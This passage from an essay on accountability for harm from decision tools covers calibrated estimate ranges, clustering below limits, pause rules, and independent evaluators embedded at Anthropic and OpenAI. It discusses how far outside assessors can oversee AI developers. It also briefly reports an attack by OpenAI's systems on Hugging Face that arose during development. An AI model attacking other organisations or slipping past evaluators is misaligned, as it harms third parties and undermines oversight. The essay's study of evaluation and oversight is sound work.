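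According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, which a range would have shown.

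Ranges can also be too narrow. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An approver who saw only the interval would have ruled out figures that were consistent with the evidence.

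A strike estimate might read "3 casualties, probably between 1 and 9; secondary explosions, passers-by and mistaken identity not included". The list of omissions is as important as the range, because without it approvers can treat an unmeasured cause of casualties as zero, as in Mosul.

Wide ranges may lead approvers to refuse good proposals or to pick whichever end suits them. Leaders should therefore decide in advance which figure in the range to compare with the threshold. For severe harms, it should be near the upper end. Analysts may then protect themselves by making every range so wide that it cannot be wrong. Staff can check for this later by counting how many results fell inside the ranges. If analysts say they are 80% sure of each range, about 80 of every 100 results should fall inside. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow, and if 99 do, they are too wide.

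### 6. Look for decisions clustered just below the limit

Once staff have records, they can easily plot the estimates and compare how many fall on each side of the limit. The jump in mortgage lending at a credit score of 620 is an example of the pattern to look for.

Estimates may cluster on the permitted side because planners changed their plans or because they changed only their numbers. A log of every revision helps reviewers tell which happened. If an estimate fell from 34 deaths to 28 when planners chose a smaller bomb, the real danger probably fell too. If it fell because someone reduced the number of people thought to be in the house, a reviewer should ask what new information justified the change.

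Planners who know about the check can aim for an estimate of 22 deaths instead of 28, which spreads out the cluster. A gradual limit gives them less to aim at. For example, senior officers could review a random 10% of proposals estimated to cause 10 deaths, half of those estimated to cause 20, and all of those estimated to cause 30.

The German banks might well have passed a test for clustering, because they had no single limit to stay under. Each small reduction in a forecast lowered their capital requirement a little. In a system like that, someone with no stake in the result should re-estimate a sample of the cases. If the new figures are consistently higher, the original ones are probably too low.

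### 7. Have outsiders compare predicted with actual harm

An outside team should receive the estimates as staff recorded them at the time, choose which cases to examine, and gather its own evidence of what happened. Nobody has publicly done this for US strike estimates. AI developers have begun to give outsiders access, but mostly to assess risks and safety claims. Outsiders could go further by comparing a developer's forecast of misuse with the misuse that follows.

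#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Six METR staff now work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in set categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

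Reviewers can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it appeared in full. METR's study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research went much deeper, drawing on internal training data and interviews. Yet *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, but without the evidence, readers must largely trust METR's judgement.

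Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. Gyges says METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

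METR's record is some evidence that it is independent. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. However, Gyges is right about METR's authority, because METR can warn the public about a release but cannot stop it.

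#### The assessors at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes that project's publication terms.

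| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and staff | A few models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, in categories that Anthropic interprets | Redactions, and nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | Redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

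The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could tell an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

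NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

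OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a jailbreak that others could copy, but without a deadline, a developer could delay publication until after a release.

A developer can also influence the result by choosing friendly evaluators or giving them a narrow task. Evaluators should therefore publish what they asked for and what the developer refused, as Transluce plans to do. Someone with the power to act should see the full report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress ask to see METR's unredacted report on Anthropic.

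### 8. Set a rule for pausing and a date on which approval expires

Hudson proposes a stop rule for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and require the Pentagon to explain the system's role publicly. No such rule applied after the strike on the school in Minab. Software engineers use a similar rule called an "error budget". When a service fails more often than they have agreed to tolerate, they release nothing new until they have understood and fixed the problem.

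Suspending only the tool could make things worse. If an air force switches off software that warns of civilians near a target but keeps bombing at the same rate, more people may die. The suspension should therefore also cover the approvals that the tool made possible. The records from step 1 help identify these approvals because they show which kinds of strike commanders would have refused without the tool.

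Leaders also have to choose how many incidents trigger a pause. Suppose a tool averages two serious incidents a year, which happen independently, and the organisation pauses at five. It will pause needlessly in about 5% of years. But if the underlying rate doubles to four, it will pause in only 37% of years. Lowering the trigger to four incidents raises those figures to 14% and 57%. For rare and severe harms, it is better to accept some needless pauses and to count near misses as well, which provides more data.

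An organisation can avoid a pause by failing to investigate. To prevent this, outsiders should be able to trigger a pause, and a credible report should count as confirmed if nobody investigates it within, say, 60 days.

Approval of the tool should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless staff justify it again with new data. People's responses change over time, as they did among Kentucky's judges and American mortgage lenders. Renewals take work and make it harder for users to plan. They also tend to become routine, so if nobody completes the review, the extra approvals should stop automatically.

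### Measuring the tool's effect

The first answers from step 1 give a rough measure of the tool's effect, but knowing about the tool may change approvers' answers. Comparing people who have the tool with people who do not gives stronger evidence.

| Method | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same organisation before and after it gets the tool | Something else may have changed at the same time |
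| Staggered introduction | Places that have the tool and places still waiting for it | The early places may already have been changing |
| Randomised access | Groups that a lottery gives the tool and groups that it does not | Needs many groups, and people may share what they learn |
| Cutoff | Cases just above and just below a limit | Covers only cases near the limit |

A before-and-after comparison is easy to make but often misleading. In Somalia, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes nine months before Project Maven arrived, so a change in strikes after its arrival could reflect the looser rules. METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar weakness. According to Brinsa, a slow period before late 2025 may have made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

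Introducing a tool to some offices before others helps separate its effect from changes that affect every office. If approvals rise from 100 to 150 in offices with the tool and from 100 to 120 in offices still waiting for it, the best estimate of the tool's effect is 30 extra approvals instead of 50. Researchers used this approach to study seat belt laws and naloxone laws, and a replication of the naloxone research found that some of the laws' dates were wrong. An organisation that introduces its own tool can record the dates accurately. It can also draw lots for the order, which stops managers from giving the tool first to offices that are already expanding.

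Randomising access is the most reliable method if the right units are randomised. In Dane County, chance determined which cases came with a printout. That design can measure how a tool affects a judge's treatment of a given case, but not whether it leads people to bring more cases. To measure total harm, a trial should randomise whole teams or offices. It also needs enough incidents. If one user in 10,000 misuses an AI feature each month, two groups of a million users would each have about 100 incidents a month, and a rise to 150 in one group would be obvious. With 20,000 users in each group, the same proportional rise would be from two incidents to three, which could easily be chance.

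Withholding a tool that may save lives is hard to justify if there is enough of it for everyone. When supplies or trainers are short, a lottery is a fair way to decide who waits.

A cutoff lets evaluators compare cases just above and below it without withholding anything, as in Albright's study of Kentucky defendants who scored 13 and 14. The comparison works only if people cannot adjust the scores. If step 6 shows that planners have been lowering estimates to get under a limit, the cases on the two sides are no longer alike. A second rule at the same cutoff also makes it unclear which rule caused the result, as in the dispute over whether resale or screening guidelines caused the jump at 620.

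### Objections to the procedure

A cap can block good decisions even when it allows exceptions. Suppose an agency has a monthly limit of 100 units of harm and approves proposals in the order they arrive. By the 20th it has used up the limit on proposals whose benefits barely exceed their harm, so on the 25th it has to refuse one whose benefit is five times its harm. The agency can reduce the problem by requiring, from the start of the month to the end, that a proposal's benefit be at least, say, twice its harm. It will still refuse some proposals that would have done more good than harm. Those refusals are easier to justify when strangers bear the harm than when the people at risk also get the benefit and have agreed to the risk.

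Harm can also be hard to attribute. If a criminal uses three companies' AI models to plan a fraud, each company can argue that the other two models would have been enough. Each company should count the whole fraud toward the cap. The industry's figures will then add up to more than the actual damage, but that does not matter if they are used to trigger a review rather than to divide up compensation.

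Catastrophes are a harder case because a developer cannot wait to count them and can only limit the estimated risk. If 100 million people use a model and the developer allows a total risk of 0.1% a year, the average user may add no more than one chance in 100 billion a year. No test can confirm a risk that small, so the developer would have to rely on arguments about what the safeguards prevent, and outsiders would have to judge those arguments.

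The most serious objection for AI developers is that competitors may not follow. A company might turn away 10 million users to stay under its cap. If every million users make 1,000 harmful requests a month and the company's filter stops 95% of them, turning those users away prevents 500 harmful answers a month. But if 8 million of those users go to a rival whose filter stops only 80%, the rival gives 1,600 more harmful answers, so the cap increases the total by 1,100. If the rival's filter were equally good, the cap would reduce the total by 100.

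A company that uses this argument to abandon its cap should have evidence of where its users would go, since every developer can make the same claim about the others. It can still record decisions, publish ranges and look for clusters without losing customers. A limit on total harm works better if it covers the whole industry, which probably requires governments. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker commitment than an industry-wide limit. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.
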